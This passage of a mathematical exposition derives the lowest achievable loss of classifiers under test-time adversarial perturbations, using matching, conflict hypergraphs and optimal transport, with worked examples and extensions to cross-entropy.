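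Consider six examples of equal weight and an attacker with a budget of ε = 0.5. Class A has examples at 0, 1.2 and −10, and class B has examples at 0.6, −0.6 and 10. Two examples from different classes conflict if they are at most 1 apart, which gives three conflicts:

| Class A | Class B | Distance | Shared point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 0 | −0.6 | 0.6 | −0.3 |

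A matching is a set of conflicts in which no example appears twice. An attacker who starts by pairing 0 with 0.6 cannot add a second pair, because 1.2 and −0.6 are too far apart to conflict. This matching gives a bound of only 1/6. Pairing 1.2 with 0.6 and 0 with −0.6 gives a matching with two pairs. No matching is larger, since −10 and 10 have no conflicts.

The attacker therefore moves 1.2 and 0.6 to 0.9, moves 0 and −0.6 to −0.3, and leaves −10 and 10 alone. The classifier misclassifies one of the two examples at each shared point, so L* is at least 2/6 = 1/3. The classifier that answers A below 5 and B above 5 is right throughout the neighbourhoods of −10, 0, 1.2 and 10. It misclassifies only 0.6 and −0.6, so its loss is also 1/3.

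The transport calculation gives the same answer. Each example has a third of its class's weight. Two of the three pairs have a charge of 0 and the pair (−10, 10) has a charge of 1, so C = 1/3 and L* = (1 − 1/3)/2 = 1/3. Step 1 of the construction keeps the example at 10, which conflicts with no other example. The construction then stops, keeping all of class A and giving up the examples at 0.6 and −0.6.

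L* is 0 for ε < 0.3, 1/3 for 0.3 ≤ ε < 4.7, and 1/2 for ε ≥ 4.7, where the attacker can also pair −10 with −0.6 and 10 with 1.2. The W₁ bound is much weaker because the two outliers raise W₁ to about 6.3. The bound is negative at ε = 0.5 and only about 0.11 at ε = 4, while L* is 1/3 at both budgets.

### Matching, vertex cover and hard classifiers

Any finite dataset with two classes forms a graph in which each example is a vertex and each conflict is an edge. The graph is bipartite because every edge joins an example in class A to one in class B. If each class has n equally weighted examples and a maximum matching has M pairs, the lowest achievable robust loss is L* = M/(2n).

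The defender must get at least one example wrong in every conflict, so the errors form a vertex cover, a set of vertices that touches every edge. The best hard classifier gets only the examples in a smallest vertex cover wrong. In the six-point dataset, 0.6 and −0.6 form such a cover. The König–Egerváry theorem states that in a bipartite graph the smallest vertex cover has as many vertices as the maximum matching has edges. Bhagoji and colleagues note that their own theorem is essentially equivalent to König–Egerváry when the space is finite.

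The matching also bounds the loss of soft classifiers, so none can beat the best hard one, as the thresholding argument also showed. In the six-point example, a soft classifier that assigns A probability 1 below −5, 1/2 between −5 and 5, and 0 above 5 also has a loss of 1/3. Any threshold below 1/2 turns it into the hard classifier that switches from A to B at 5.

*Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2021) uses the same graph to bound cross-entropy, a common training loss. The optimal probabilities for this loss need not be 0 or 1.

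### Computing the matching

In their 2019 experiments, Bhagoji and colleagues took 2,000 training images from each of two classes and computed all 4 million distances between images in different classes. They gave each pair a value of 1 if its distance exceeded 2ε and 0 otherwise. They then used the linear sum assignment routine in the Python library SciPy to find the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total value.

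The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, takes on the order of k³ steps for k examples per class. Because every charge is 0 or 1, the Hopcroft–Karp algorithm for maximum matching also works, and it takes on the order of E√k steps for E conflicts. With k = 2,000, k³ is 8 billion, while E√k is about 180 million even if every pair conflicts. Both algorithms run in polynomial time, as does the maximum-flow algorithm that can be used when examples have unequal weights. Dohmatob also computes the optimal attack by bipartite matching, following an algorithm that Harel and Mannor designed to test whether two samples are nearly alike.

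L* depends strongly on the norm used to limit the attack. On MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing images), Bhagoji and colleagues found that L* under ℓ∞ attacks was almost always 0 until the budget reached 0.5, where it became 1/2. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. They therefore compared L* with the losses of trained networks mainly under ℓ2 attacks, where L* rises more gradually.

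### Two Gaussian classes

Matching needs a finite list of examples. For two Gaussian classes, Bhagoji and colleagues found L* for the whole distribution. Class A has mean μ and class B has mean −μ. Both have covariance matrix Σ and the same total weight. The attacker may add to any input a vector z with ‖z‖ ≤ ε, in any chosen norm. Then

L* = Q(α*), where α* = min over ‖z‖ ≤ ε of √((μ − z)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ − z)).

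Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. The quantity under the root is the squared length of μ − z, measured in units of the data's spread. The attacker tries to make this length as small as the budget allows. Finding the minimum is a small convex program, which standard software solves quickly.

The proof uses an attack plan and a classifier with the same loss. The attacker shifts all of class A by −z and all of class B by z, so the means become ±(μ − z). The defender's best reply to these two Gaussians has loss Q(√((μ − z)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ − z))). Each z therefore gives a lower bound on L*, and the largest of these bounds, reached at z*, is Q(α*).

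The matching classifier answers A when wᵀx > 0, where w = Σ⁻¹(μ − z*). The attacker's best shift against it is the one that changes wᵀx the most. This is again z*, because if another permitted z had a larger wᵀz, moving z* slightly towards it would reduce the length further. After the shift, wᵀx has mean α*² and standard deviation α* in class A, so the classifier's robust loss is Q(α*²/α*) = Q(α*). A linear classifier is therefore optimal among all classifiers. If ‖μ‖ ≤ ε, the attacker can merge the classes completely, so α* = 0 and L* = 1/2.

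### How the best classifier changes with the budget

When the attacker's norm matches the shape of the data, the budget ε affects the loss but not the best classifier. For example, if the attack is in ℓ2, every feature has variance 1 and ε ≤ ‖μ‖, then α* = ‖μ‖ − ε and the best boundary lies halfway between the means. For ‖μ‖ = 2, the loss rises from Q(2) ≈ 0.023 without an attacker to Q(1.5) ≈ 0.067 at ε = 0.5. Pydi and Jog point out that once ε exceeds ‖μ‖, the halfway boundary has a loss above 1/2, so it is better to give every input the same label.

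Under an ℓ∞ attack on the same kind of data, the attacker can shift every feature separately. If all the means are positive, the best shift is zᵢ = min(μᵢ, ε), which leaves a mean of μᵢ − ε or zero, and the best weight on feature i is whatever remains. Consider one strong feature with mean 1.5 and a hundred weak ones with mean 0.2, each with variance 1:

| Budget ε | Best weight on the strong feature | Best weight on each weak feature | L* | Robust loss of the classifier that is best at ε = 0 |
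|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.043 | 0.051 |
| 0.2 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.097 | 0.218 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.115 | 0.532 |

Without an attacker, the weak features are very informative together, and ignoring them would raise a classifier's loss from 0.006 to 0.067. But the attacker can shift all hundred at once, and at ε = 0.3 a classifier that relies on them does worse than guessing. From ε = 0.2 on, the attacker can make them uninformative, so the best classifier uses only the strong feature. This threshold is the same condition, ε ≥ |μᵢ|, that made a feature non-robust in Balcan and colleagues' game. Beyond ε = 0.2, L* rises more slowly because increasing ε further only weakens the one remaining feature.

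Accuracy and robustness can also conflict when the data have a single feature. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) derives optimal robust classifiers for Gaussian classes of unequal size and proves that no classifier minimises both the ordinary and the robust loss in that setting. For example, if the means are ±1, the variance is 1, and the class at −1 has 70% of the weight, the best threshold is ln(7/3)/(2(1 − ε)). It rises from 0.42 without an attacker to 0.85 at ε = 0.5, because the attacker pushes the classes closer together and the optimal classifier then favours the larger class more strongly.

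Unequal variances have a similar effect. Pydi and Jog solved the one-dimensional case for classes with equal weights but different variances. When both means are 0, the best classifier assigns points between −m and m to the narrower class and all other points to the wider class. At the best m, the wider class's density at m + ε equals the narrower class's density at m − ε. For standard deviations of 1 and 2, m grows from 1.36 without an attacker to 2.35 at ε = 0.5, and L* rises from 0.34 to 0.46.

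### Learning the Gaussian means from examples

These formulas assume that the defender knows μ. Bhagoji and colleagues also asked how low the expected robust loss can be when the defender has to learn μ from n labelled examples. In their model, every feature has variance 1, and each coordinate of μ comes from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1/m. The defender's estimate μ̂ is the sum of the examples, with those from class B negated, divided by m + n. The defender then faces the two-Gaussian problem with μ̂ in place of μ. The lowest expected loss is the average of the resulting Q(α*) over all possible training sets.

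The published formula needs a small correction because it uses a variance of 1 for the next example around μ̂ and omits the additional 1/(m + n) from the learner's uncertainty about μ. For one feature, m = n = 1 and no attacker, the formula gives 0.304, while the true minimum is 1/3. Dividing α* by √(1 + 1/(m + n)) before applying Q fixes the error, which is negligible when m + n is large.

With 10,000 features and m = 100, the corrected formula gives a loss of about 16% after one training example without an attacker. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.05 raises this to almost 50%, because nearly every coordinate of μ̂ is smaller than 0.05 and the attacker can erase it. The loss under attack is still about 30% with 10 examples, but falls to about 0.01% with 100. In this model, robust classification is easy for a defender who knows μ but difficult for one who has seen only a few examples.

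Schmidt and colleagues earlier studied the case in which m grows like √d, where d is the number of features. They showed that the number of examples needed for robust learning lies between constant multiples of ε²d/log d and ε²d. Their lower bound counts only cases in which the attacker can make the two classes indistinguishable to the learner. Bhagoji and colleagues also count cases in which the classes remain distinguishable but noisy, and report that this removes the log d factor between the two bounds.

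### Where the argument fails with a third class

With more than two classes, plans still give lower bounds and classifiers still give upper bounds, but pairing no longer covers everything the attacker can do. A charge on pairs contains no information about whether three neighbourhoods share a point. For three equally weighted examples from different classes, L* = 2/3 if all three neighbourhoods share a point, because the attacker can merge the examples there, but L* = 1/2 if each pair shares a point and all three do not.

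The König–Egerváry theorem no longer applies either, because the conflict graph need not be bipartite. When three examples share points only in pairs, their conflicts form a triangle. The largest matching in this triangle has one conflict, but the smallest vertex cover has two examples. A soft classifier can give all three examples q = 1/2, whereas a hard classifier can classify only one correctly, for a loss of 2/3. Dai and colleagues show that finding the best hard classifier then means finding the heaviest set of examples with no conflicts between them. This takes polynomial time in a bipartite graph but is NP-hard in general.

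## Exact results for three or more classes

With three or more classes, a linear program still gives L* exactly, but it must cover every group of examples that the attacker can merge, not just the pairs. Dai and colleagues record these groups in a conflict hypergraph, a generalization of a graph in which each edge, called a hyperedge, can join any number of vertices instead of only two.

### The conflict hypergraph

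The vertices are the examples, and example v has weight p_v. A set of examples is a hyperedge if their labels all differ and their neighbourhoods share a point, so with K classes a hyperedge has at most K members. Removing some members from a hyperedge leaves another hyperedge, because the remaining neighbourhoods still share the point. Each single example is a hyperedge of size one.

Three examples, a cat, a dog and a fox, lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle with side 1. Each has weight 1/3, and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget of ε, so each example's neighbourhood is a disc of radius ε. Any two discs first meet at the midpoint of a side, when ε = 0.5. All three first meet at the centre of the triangle, when ε = 1/√3 ≈ 0.577, because every other point is farther than that from at least one corner. Between these two budgets, the attacker can turn any two of the animals into the same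 input, but not all three.

For an ℓ2 attacker, a set of examples with different labels is a hyperedge exactly when some ball of radius ε contains them all. Dai and colleagues check this using only the distances between the examples, which avoids working with thousands of pixel coordinates. If D is the matrix of squared distances and 1 is a column of ones, the smallest sphere that passes through all the examples has a radius r given by

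r² = 1 / (2 · 1ᵀD⁻¹1),

provided that D has an inverse. For the triangle, D has zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere, so 1ᵀD⁻¹1 = 3/2 and r = 1/√3. A smaller ball may also contain the examples without touching all of them. In an obtuse triangle, for instance, the smallest disc has the longest side as its diameter, so all three examples conflict as soon as the two farthest apart do. Under ℓ∞ the neighbourhoods are boxes, and boxes that overlap in pairs always have a point in common. Three examples that conflict only in pairs therefore cannot occur in that norm.

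### From conflicts to a linear program

Let q assign each example v a number q_v between 0 and 1. Then q is achievable if some soft classifier gives v's true label a probability of at least q_v throughout v's neighbourhood, for every example v. Dai and colleagues prove that q is achievable exactly when, for every hyperedge, the values q_v of its examples add up to at most 1.

The proof of one direction is the same as for two conflicting examples. Each member of a hyperedge needs a different label at the shared point, so their entries cannot sum to more than 1.

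For the other direction, suppose that q satisfies all these inequalities. The following rule gives a classifier that achieves it:

1. At an input x̃, find all examples whose neighbourhoods contain x̃.
2. Give each label the largest q among the examples found with that label, or 0 if there are none.
3. Give any remaining probability to an arbitrary label.

The construction works as long as step 2 assigns at most 1 in total. The examples with the largest q for each label have different labels, and the attacker can move all of them to x̃, so they form a hyperedge and their entries add up to at most 1. Every example v also gets at least q_v wherever the attacker moves it, because step 1 finds v at every point of its neighbourhood.

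The search over all possible classifiers thus reduces to a search over one number per example:

1 − L* = max Σ p_v q_v, subject to q_v ≥ 0 and Σ q_v ≤ 1 over the members of every hyperedge.

In matrix form, this is the maximum of pᵀq subject to q ≥ 0 and Bq ≤ 1. Each row of B represents a hyperedge, with a 1 for each example in it and a 0 for every other example. B can have an enormous number of rows, but each gives a simple inequality.

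In the triangle, only the hyperedges of size one exist below ε = 0.5, so every q can be 1 and L* = 0. From 0.5 up to 0.577 there are three more inequalities:

q_cat + q_dog ≤ 1, q_dog + q_fox ≤ 1, q_cat + q_fox ≤ 1.

Adding these inequalities gives 2(q_cat + q_dog + q_fox) ≤ 3, so the average of the three entries is at most 1/2. Setting all three to 1/2 reaches this limit, so L* = 1/2. From 0.577 on, the inequality q_cat + q_dog + q_fox ≤ 1 also applies, so the largest possible average falls to 1/3 and L* rises to 2/3.

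At ε = 0.55, the optimal classifier splits its probability evenly between two labels wherever two discs overlap. In the rest of each disc, it can assign probability 1 to that disc's own label. The centre of the triangle lies outside all three discs, so the classifier can output anything there. García Trillos and García Trillos point out that optimal classifiers need not be unique, because their outputs can differ at points the attacker cannot reach.

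### The attacker's plan

The dual program gives each hyperedge e a multiplier z_e. It minimises the sum of the z_e, while requiring that the multipliers of the hyperedges containing each example v add up to at least p_v. A solution is a fractional cover, because several hyperedges may each cover part of an example's weight.

The attacker turns a cover into a plan by picking one shared point for each hyperedge and sending up to z_e of each member's weight there. No label then receives more than z_e from that hyperedge, so the classifier can label at most z_e of that weight correctly. Summing over hyperedges, every classifier has a robust loss of at least 1 − Σ z_e. By strong duality, this bound equals L* for the best cover.

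When only pairs conflict in the triangle, the best cover gives each pair a multiplier of 1/6. The attacker moves the cat to its midpoint with the dog half the time and to its midpoint with the fox the other half, and treats the dog and fox likewise. Each midpoint then receives probability 1/6 from each of two labels. The multipliers add up to 1/2, so L* ≥ 1/2. When all three conflict at once, the best cover gives the triple a multiplier of 1/3, and the attacker moves every example to the centre.

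If an optimal cover gives an example v more coverage than its weight requires, the attacker has some choice about where to send it. In that case q_v = 0 in every optimal solution, so the best classifiers have no chance of classifying v correctly under the worst-case attack.

Unequal weights change the picture. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the weights, then

- 1 − L* = max(p₁, p₂, p₃, 1/2) when the examples conflict only in pairs;
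- 1 − L* = max(p₁, p₂, p₃) when all three share a point.

Dai and colleagues label these expressions L*, but they are the optimal robust accuracy, 1 − L*. The triple conflict therefore matters only if every weight is below 1/2. With weights of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, L* is 0.5 without the triple and 0.6 with it. The optimal cover without the triple puts p_i + p_j − 1/2 on each pair {i, j}, which gives 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10 in this example.

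With weights of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, L* is 0.4 in both cases, and the best classifier always gives the label of the heaviest example. García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2022) work through the attacker's side of this case in *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification*. The attacker matches both lighter examples against parts of the heaviest one and leaves the remaining 0.2 of its weight in place. If the attacker instead sent a small weight η of each lighter example to their common midpoint, another 2η of the heaviest example's weight would be unmatched, and the defender's accuracy would rise from 0.6 to 0.6 + η.

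Merging as many classes as possible can also be a mistake for the attacker. Suppose that six examples have equal weight, and that three of them, a cat, a dog and a fox, all share a point. Each of these three also conflicts with its own partner, an example that has no other conflicts. If the attacker merges the cat, dog and fox, the defender gets one of them and all three partners right, which is four of the six. If the attacker instead merges each of the three with its partner, the defender gets only three right.

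### Why hard classifiers fall short

For a hard classifier, every entry of q is 0 or 1, and no two of the examples it protects (those with q = 1) can conflict. Larger conflicts add no restriction, because any two of their members already conflict. In the triangle, the best hard classifier can therefore protect only one example from ε = 0.5 on, and its loss is 2/3 whether or not the three discs share a point. A soft classifier does better only when ε is between 0.5 and 0.577.

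This follows from the shape of the feasible region, which is a polytope (a solid with flat faces). A linear program over a polytope always reaches its maximum at a corner. With two classes, every corner has only zeros and ones as coordinates, so some hard classifier is optimal. In the triangle with only pairwise conflicts, the corners are (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1/2, 1/2, 1/2). The last corner corresponds to no hard classifier, but it is optimal when the weights are equal. Adding the triple conflict removes that corner and leaves only the other four.

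A mixture of two hard classifiers can reach the fractional corner even when each has a robust loss of 1. Where two discs overlap, let F prefer cat to dog, dog to fox and fox to cat, and let G have the opposite preferences. The attacker can fool either classifier on every example by moving the example to the overlap where that classifier prefers the other class. But for any given example, F and G fail in different overlaps, so if the defender tosses a fair coin to choose between them after the attacker has moved, the loss is only 1/2. Dbouk and Shanbhag's formula for mixing two classifiers gives the same result, with η₁ = η₂ = r = 1.

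García Trillos and colleagues conclude that, for three such points, each with weight below 1/2, no hard classifier can be part of an equilibrium. A classifier in equilibrium must have a robust loss of L* = 1/2, and every hard classifier has a higher robust loss.

Fractional corners can also arise without triangles. Put five examples at the vertices of a regular pentagon with side 1 and label them cat, dog, cat, dog and fox in order. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, each example conflicts only with its two neighbours. Setting every q to 1/2 gives L* = 1/2, but a hard classifier can protect at most two of the five examples, so it loses at least 3/5. With two classes, the labels would have to alternate around any closed chain of conflicts, which is impossible if the chain has an odd number of examples. Boxes can overlap in the same pattern, so the gap between hard and soft classifiers can also occur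 under ℓ∞.

With K classes, the best hard classifier has at least 2/K of the robust accuracy of an optimal soft classifier. The two labels that contribute most to the soft classifier's robust accuracy together account for at least 2/K of it. If we keep only the examples with those labels, the problem has two classes, and some hard classifier does at least as well on it as the soft one. For K = 3 no better guarantee is possible, because the triangle has a robust accuracy of 1/3 with hard classifiers and 1/2 with soft ones.

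Dai and colleagues observed a similar effect on synthetic data. They drew 1,000 points from each of three Gaussian classes in the plane, with means at distance 3 from the origin, and solved the full program at a range of budgets. They compared L* with the loss of the better of two hard classifiers: one that divides the plane into three sectors and one that always gives the same label. This loss matched L* up to about ε = 2.5 for a variance of 0.05 and about 2.3 for a variance of 0.5, then exceeded it at larger budgets. Evenly spaced means at this distance form a triangle with side 5.2, so pairs of means conflict from ε = 2.6 and all three from ε = 3. Some points conflict at smaller budgets because they are spread around the means. At larger budgets, many points had an optimal q near 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3 instead of 0 or 1.

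### Covering the altered classes with one distribution

García Trillos and colleagues, who call a hyperedge a "valid interaction", reached the same value through optimal transport. *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds* (García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) notes that the two groups worked independently.

Let μ_i be the distribution of class i, with a total mass equal to the weight of that class. The attacker changes it to μ̃_i at a cost C(μ_i, μ̃_i). For an attacker with a fixed budget, this cost is 0 if no mass moves farther than ε and infinite otherwise. The defender's best reply names the heaviest label at each point. The weight it gets right equals the total mass of the smallest distribution λ that is at least as large as every μ̃_i everywhere. Hence

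1 − L* = min { mass of λ + Σ C(μ_i, μ̃_i) }, subject to λ ≥ μ̃_i for every class i.

García Trillos and colleagues call this a generalised barycentre problem. An ordinary barycentre of several distributions is the distribution to which they can all be moved at the lowest total transport cost. Here the classes may have different masses, and each has to fill only part of λ. But the attacker wants them to overlap as much as possible so that λ is small.

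Cutting λ into layers according to which labels overlap connects it with the hypergraph. If cat, dog and fox have weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 at some point, that point has three layers of mass 0.1 each: one with all three labels, one with cat and dog, and one with cat alone. The layers add up to 0.3, the mass of λ at that point. Each layer corresponds to groups of original examples that the attacker has brought together, and its mass is the sum of their multipliers z_e.

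This leads to a multimarginal transport problem, which matches several distributions at once. For each set of labels A, let π_A describe how much mass the attacker groups together, taking one input from each class in A. The groups containing class i must together use up all of μ_i. Then

1 − L* = min Σ over A of ∫ (1 + c_A) dπ_A,

where c_A is the lowest total cost of moving all members of a group to one point. Each group adds 1 per unit of mass, however many classes it contains, so larger groups cover more examples for the same price. With a fixed budget, c_A is 0 for a hyperedge and infinite for any other group. On a finite dataset, π_A therefore just lists the multipliers z_e. The transport problem requires exact coverage whereas the hypergraph program allows too much, but this makes no difference. If a group covers an example unnecessarily, the attacker can drop the example and still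 have a valid group.

The dual of the transport problem looks for functions g_i, one for each class, with the highest total average, subject to

Σ g_i(x_i) ≤ 1 + c_A, summed over the classes in A, for every group.

With a fixed budget these are the hypergraph inequalities again, and g_i(x_i) is the robustly correct probability q. For the triangle, the solutions compare as follows:

| | 0.5 ≤ ε < 0.577 | ε ≥ 0.577 |
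|---|---|---|
| An optimal q | 1/2 for each example | 1 for one example, 0 for the others |
| Optimal cover z | 1/6 on each pair | 1/3 on the triple |
| Optimal λ | 1/6 at the midpoint of each side | 1/3 at the centre |
| Mass of λ | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| L* | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Loss of the best hard classifier | 2/3 | 2/3 |

With two classes, every unit of paired mass lowers the total by 1, so the problem reduces to the matching described earlier.

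García Trillos and colleagues also combine all the π_A into one standard transport problem. It has K copies of the whole dataset and a dummy element that fills the empty places in groups of fewer than K examples. General-purpose multimarginal algorithms can then solve it, though they become very slow beyond about four classes.

### Continuous data and attackers who pay by distance

The hypergraph needs a finite list of examples, but the transport formulation also works for continuous distributions. It also allows many other penalties on the attacker. For instance, the attacker might be free to move an example any distance d, with a penalty proportional to d or to a power of d. The payoff is then the classification loss minus the penalty. García Trillos and colleagues sketch an argument that this corresponds to limiting the average of d (or of its power) instead of the distance for each example,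 but the relation between the penalty and the limit is not explicit.

Suppose the attacker in the triangle incurs a penalty of 0.5 per unit of distance. The total penalty is 0.5 for bringing two examples together and 0.5 × 3 × 0.577 ≈ 0.866 for bringing all three to the centre. The three g values can therefore sum to at most 1.866, an average of 0.622. Setting each to 0.622 also satisfies the inequality for pairs, whose limit is 1.5, so the value of the game is 1 − 0.622 = 0.378. The attacker achieves this value by moving all three examples to the centre, which produces a loss of 0.667 and an average penalty of 0.289.

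The general formula for the best classifier gives label i the probability

f_i(x̃) = max{ sup over x of (g_i(x) − c(x, x̃)), 0 },

where x ranges over the inputs of class i. In the example, the cat's label gets 0.622 at the cat's own corner, and its probability then falls by 0.5 per unit of distance until it reaches 0. All three labels have probability 1/3 at the centre. Wherever the probabilities add up to less than 1, the defender can assign the rest freely. Moving an example towards the centre raises the loss by exactly what the attacker pays, so the attacker gains nothing from it. Above a price of about 1.155 per unit, moving is never worthwhile and the value is 0. The journal version of the paper placed the comparison with 0 inside the supremum, which could produce negative probabilities far from the data. García Trillos and colleagues corrected this in a later revision.

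Under general conditions on the cost, they prove that the order of play does not affect the value of this game. Optimal solutions of the transport problem and its dual also give an equilibrium if the classifier in the formula is measurable. This is consistent with the theorem by Pinot and colleagues that a game with a penalty for distance has no pure equilibrium, because that theorem covers only defenders who do not randomise. A defender who randomises can let the probabilities fall gradually with distance, as in the triangle.

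### Does an optimal classifier exist?

On a finite dataset, the linear program has an optimal q and the three-step rule turns it into a classifier, so some classifier always attains L*. With continuous data and a fixed budget, however, the cost jumps from 0 to infinity at distance ε. García Trillos and García Trillos warn that the formula for the best classifier may then fail to give a measurable function, which would leave its loss undefined.

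García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2023), in *On the existence of solutions to adversarial training in multiclass classification*, proved that an optimal soft classifier exists for any number of classes and any data distribution in Euclidean space, with or without a density. The classifier is Borel measurable and forms an equilibrium with some attacker plan. This extends Pydi and Jog's equilibrium result from two labels to any number, if the defender may use soft classifiers.

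The proof approximates the fixed budget with a sequence of penalties. At stage n, the attacker may exceed ε, but incurs a penalty of n per unit of excess distance, up to a maximum of n. This penalty is continuous, so the earlier theory supplies optimal functions g_i and a measurable classifier. As n grows, the penalties rise towards the strict limit set by the fixed budget. Because the functions g_i stay between 0 and 1, García Trillos and colleagues can choose a subsequence that converges in a weak sense. They then show that the limit gives a measurable optimal classifier for the original game.

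They also compare closed neighbourhoods, which include points at distance exactly ε, with open ones, which do not. The optimal losses agree for all but at most countably many budgets, and wherever they agree, every optimal classifier for the closed version is also optimal for the open one. In the triangle, the exceptions are the two budgets at which new conflicts appear. At ε = 0.5 the open discs do not overlap, so L* is 0 instead of 1/2, and at ε = 1/√3 it is 1/2 instead of 2/3.

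With two classes, thresholding turns an optimal soft classifier into an optimal hard one. Earlier work on two classes also proved that an optimal classifier exists for open neighbourhoods at every budget, including the exceptional ones. The proof writes the robust loss as the ordinary loss plus a penalty for how far the probability of the true label can fall within distance ε. It then adjusts each label's probability separately. This works with two labels because the first probability determines the second. With three or more, the adjusted probabilities could add up to more than 1, so the method does not carry over directly.

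## Cross-entropy and other training losses

L* bounds an error rate, but developers train networks by minimising a surrogate loss. A tiny change to a network's parameters usually leaves every predicted label unchanged, so the gradient of the error rate is usually zero and can't guide training. The most common surrogate is the cross-entropy −ln h(x)_y, where h(x)_y is the probability that the classifier gives the true label. The loss is about 0.11 when this probability is 0.9, ln 2 ≈ 0.69 when it is 0.5, and infinite when it is 0.

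The best attack on a given soft classifier is the same for cross-entropy as for error probability, because both −ln h(x̃)_y and 1 − h(x̃)_y grow as the true label's probability falls. An example with robustly correct probability q therefore has a loss of −ln q instead of 1 − q. However, the defender's best reply to a fixed attacker plan changes. If cats make up 70% of the weight at an altered point, a defender minimizing errors answers "cat" there, while a defender minimizing cross-entropy gives "cat" a probability of 0.7. The resulting loss is the conditional entropy of the label, which measures how uncertain the label remains after the defender sees the altered input. Any attacker plan still gives a lower bound that holds for every classifier, and the best plan leaves the label most uncertain.

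### The program for two classes

Which values of q a classifier can achieve depends only on which neighbourhoods share a point, so the constraints are the same for every loss. In their 2021 paper, Bhagoji and colleagues kept the constraints for two classes and replaced the objective:

minimise −Σ p_v ln q_v, subject to 0 ≤ q_v ≤ 1 for every example and q_u + q_v ≤ 1 for every conflict.

This is a convex program, so any local minimum is also global. Its optimal value is the graph entropy, which Körner introduced in 1973 for a coding problem in information theory.

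For a cat of weight 0.7 and a dog of weight 0.3 that conflict, the optimal q is 0.7 for the cat and 0.3 for the dog, and the lowest cross-entropy is 0.611. The classifier that always answers "cat" achieves L* = 0.3 but has infinite cross-entropy, because it assigns probability 0 to "dog". The cross-entropy optimum, used as a soft classifier, errs with probability 1 − (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.42. Always choosing its more probable label lowers this error to 0.3. Bhagoji and colleagues report that rounding the optimal probabilities this way recovered the values of L* from their 2019 paper, as long as they gave all ties to the same class.

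Their algorithm, OptProb, solves the program by repeated splitting:

1. Guess that all class A examples have the same q, equal to class A's share of the total weight, and that all class B examples have the remaining share.
2. Give each example the weight p_v/q_v and find the heaviest set of examples with no conflicts between them.
3. If this set is no heavier than one class alone, the guess is optimal.
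4. Otherwise, put the class A examples inside the set together with the class B examples outside it, put all other examples in a second group, and start again on each group separately.

Step 2 is a linear program, which Bhagoji and colleagues solve as a maximum-flow problem. For the earlier dataset of six points on a line, the first guess is 1/2 for every example. The heaviest set consists of all of class A and the example at 10, so 10 forms its own group and gets q = 1. The next guess is 3/5 for class A and 2/5 for class B, and −10 splits off. For the last four examples, 0, 1.2, 0.6 and −0.6, 1/2 is optimal. The lowest cross-entropy is therefore (4/6) ln 2 ≈ 0.462, while L* is 1/3.

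In the worst case each split removes only one example, but the algorithm took tens of seconds on pairs of classes from standard image datasets. It was up to 3,000 times faster than a general-purpose convex solver, which took more than 10,000 seconds on CIFAR-10 at any ℓ2 budget above 5.6.

For two Gaussian classes with the same covariance, the attacker shifts the classes by z* under both losses. With equal weights, the best soft classifier gives class A the probability 1/(1 + exp(−wᵀx)), where w = 2Σ⁻¹(μ − z*). Its boundary minimises the error rate.

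### Optimal probabilities as training labels

Ordinary training pushes a network to assign probability 1 to the true label of every image. The optimal q gives the probability that an optimal classifier can assign to each image's true label under attack, so Bhagoji and colleagues tried using it as a soft label. At large attack budgets, some images have an optimal q below 1/2, and training on those values would push the network to predict the wrong class. They therefore set a minimum for the true label's probability.

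On two classes of Fashion-MNIST with an ℓ2 budget of 5.0, these clipped soft labels lowered a network's cross-entropy under AutoAttack from 0.451 to 0.419 on the training images and from 0.451 to 0.420 on test images. The lowest achievable value on the training images was 0.401. At a budget of 4.6, the training cross-entropy fell from 0.349 to 0.326, and the lowest achievable value was 0.305.

The remaining gaps are probably larger than they look. A bigger network, trained with ordinary labels at a budget of 5.0, had a measured training loss of 0.387, below the minimum any classifier can achieve. The attack must have missed some of the worst alterations, perhaps because AutoAttack searches for misclassified inputs rather than the highest cross-entropy. Missed alterations could also explain some of the gain from soft labels.

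### Three or more classes

García Trillos and García Trillos extended the program to any number of classes in October 2025. With a fixed budget, it becomes

minimise −Σ p_v ln q_v, subject to q_v ≥ 0 and Σ q_v ≤ 1 over the members of every hyperedge.

The constraints are the same as in the linear program for L*. In the triangle of cat, dog and fox, when only pairs conflict, the optimal q is 1/2 for each example, so the lowest cross-entropy is ln 2 ≈ 0.693 and L* is 1/2. When all three share a point, the optimal q is 1/3 for each, the lowest cross-entropy is ln 3 ≈ 1.099 and L* is 2/3. In this second case the linear program has many optimal solutions, including one with q = 1 for the cat and q = 0 for the other two, but the cross-entropy program has only one because its objective is strictly convex.

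Larger conflicts can raise the lowest achievable cross-entropy even when they don't affect L*. With weights of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, L* is 0.4 whether or not the three examples share a point, but the lowest cross-entropy is 0.673 if they conflict only in pairs and 0.938 if all three share a point. When they conflict only in pairs, the best plan for raising the error rate leaves 0.2 of the heaviest example's weight in place, where its label is certain. An attacker who wants high cross-entropy instead spreads all 0.6 over the two midpoints, so that 60% of the weight at each midpoint has the heaviest example's label.

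The optimal classifier has an explicit form. It follows the rule for L*, except that it divides the labels' values at each input by their sum instead of assigning any leftover probability freely. If the attacker pays for distance instead of having a fixed budget, the formula becomes

f_i(x̃) = exp(s_i(x̃)) / Σ_j exp(s_j(x̃)), where s_i(x̃) = sup over x of (φ_i(x) − c(x, x̃)).

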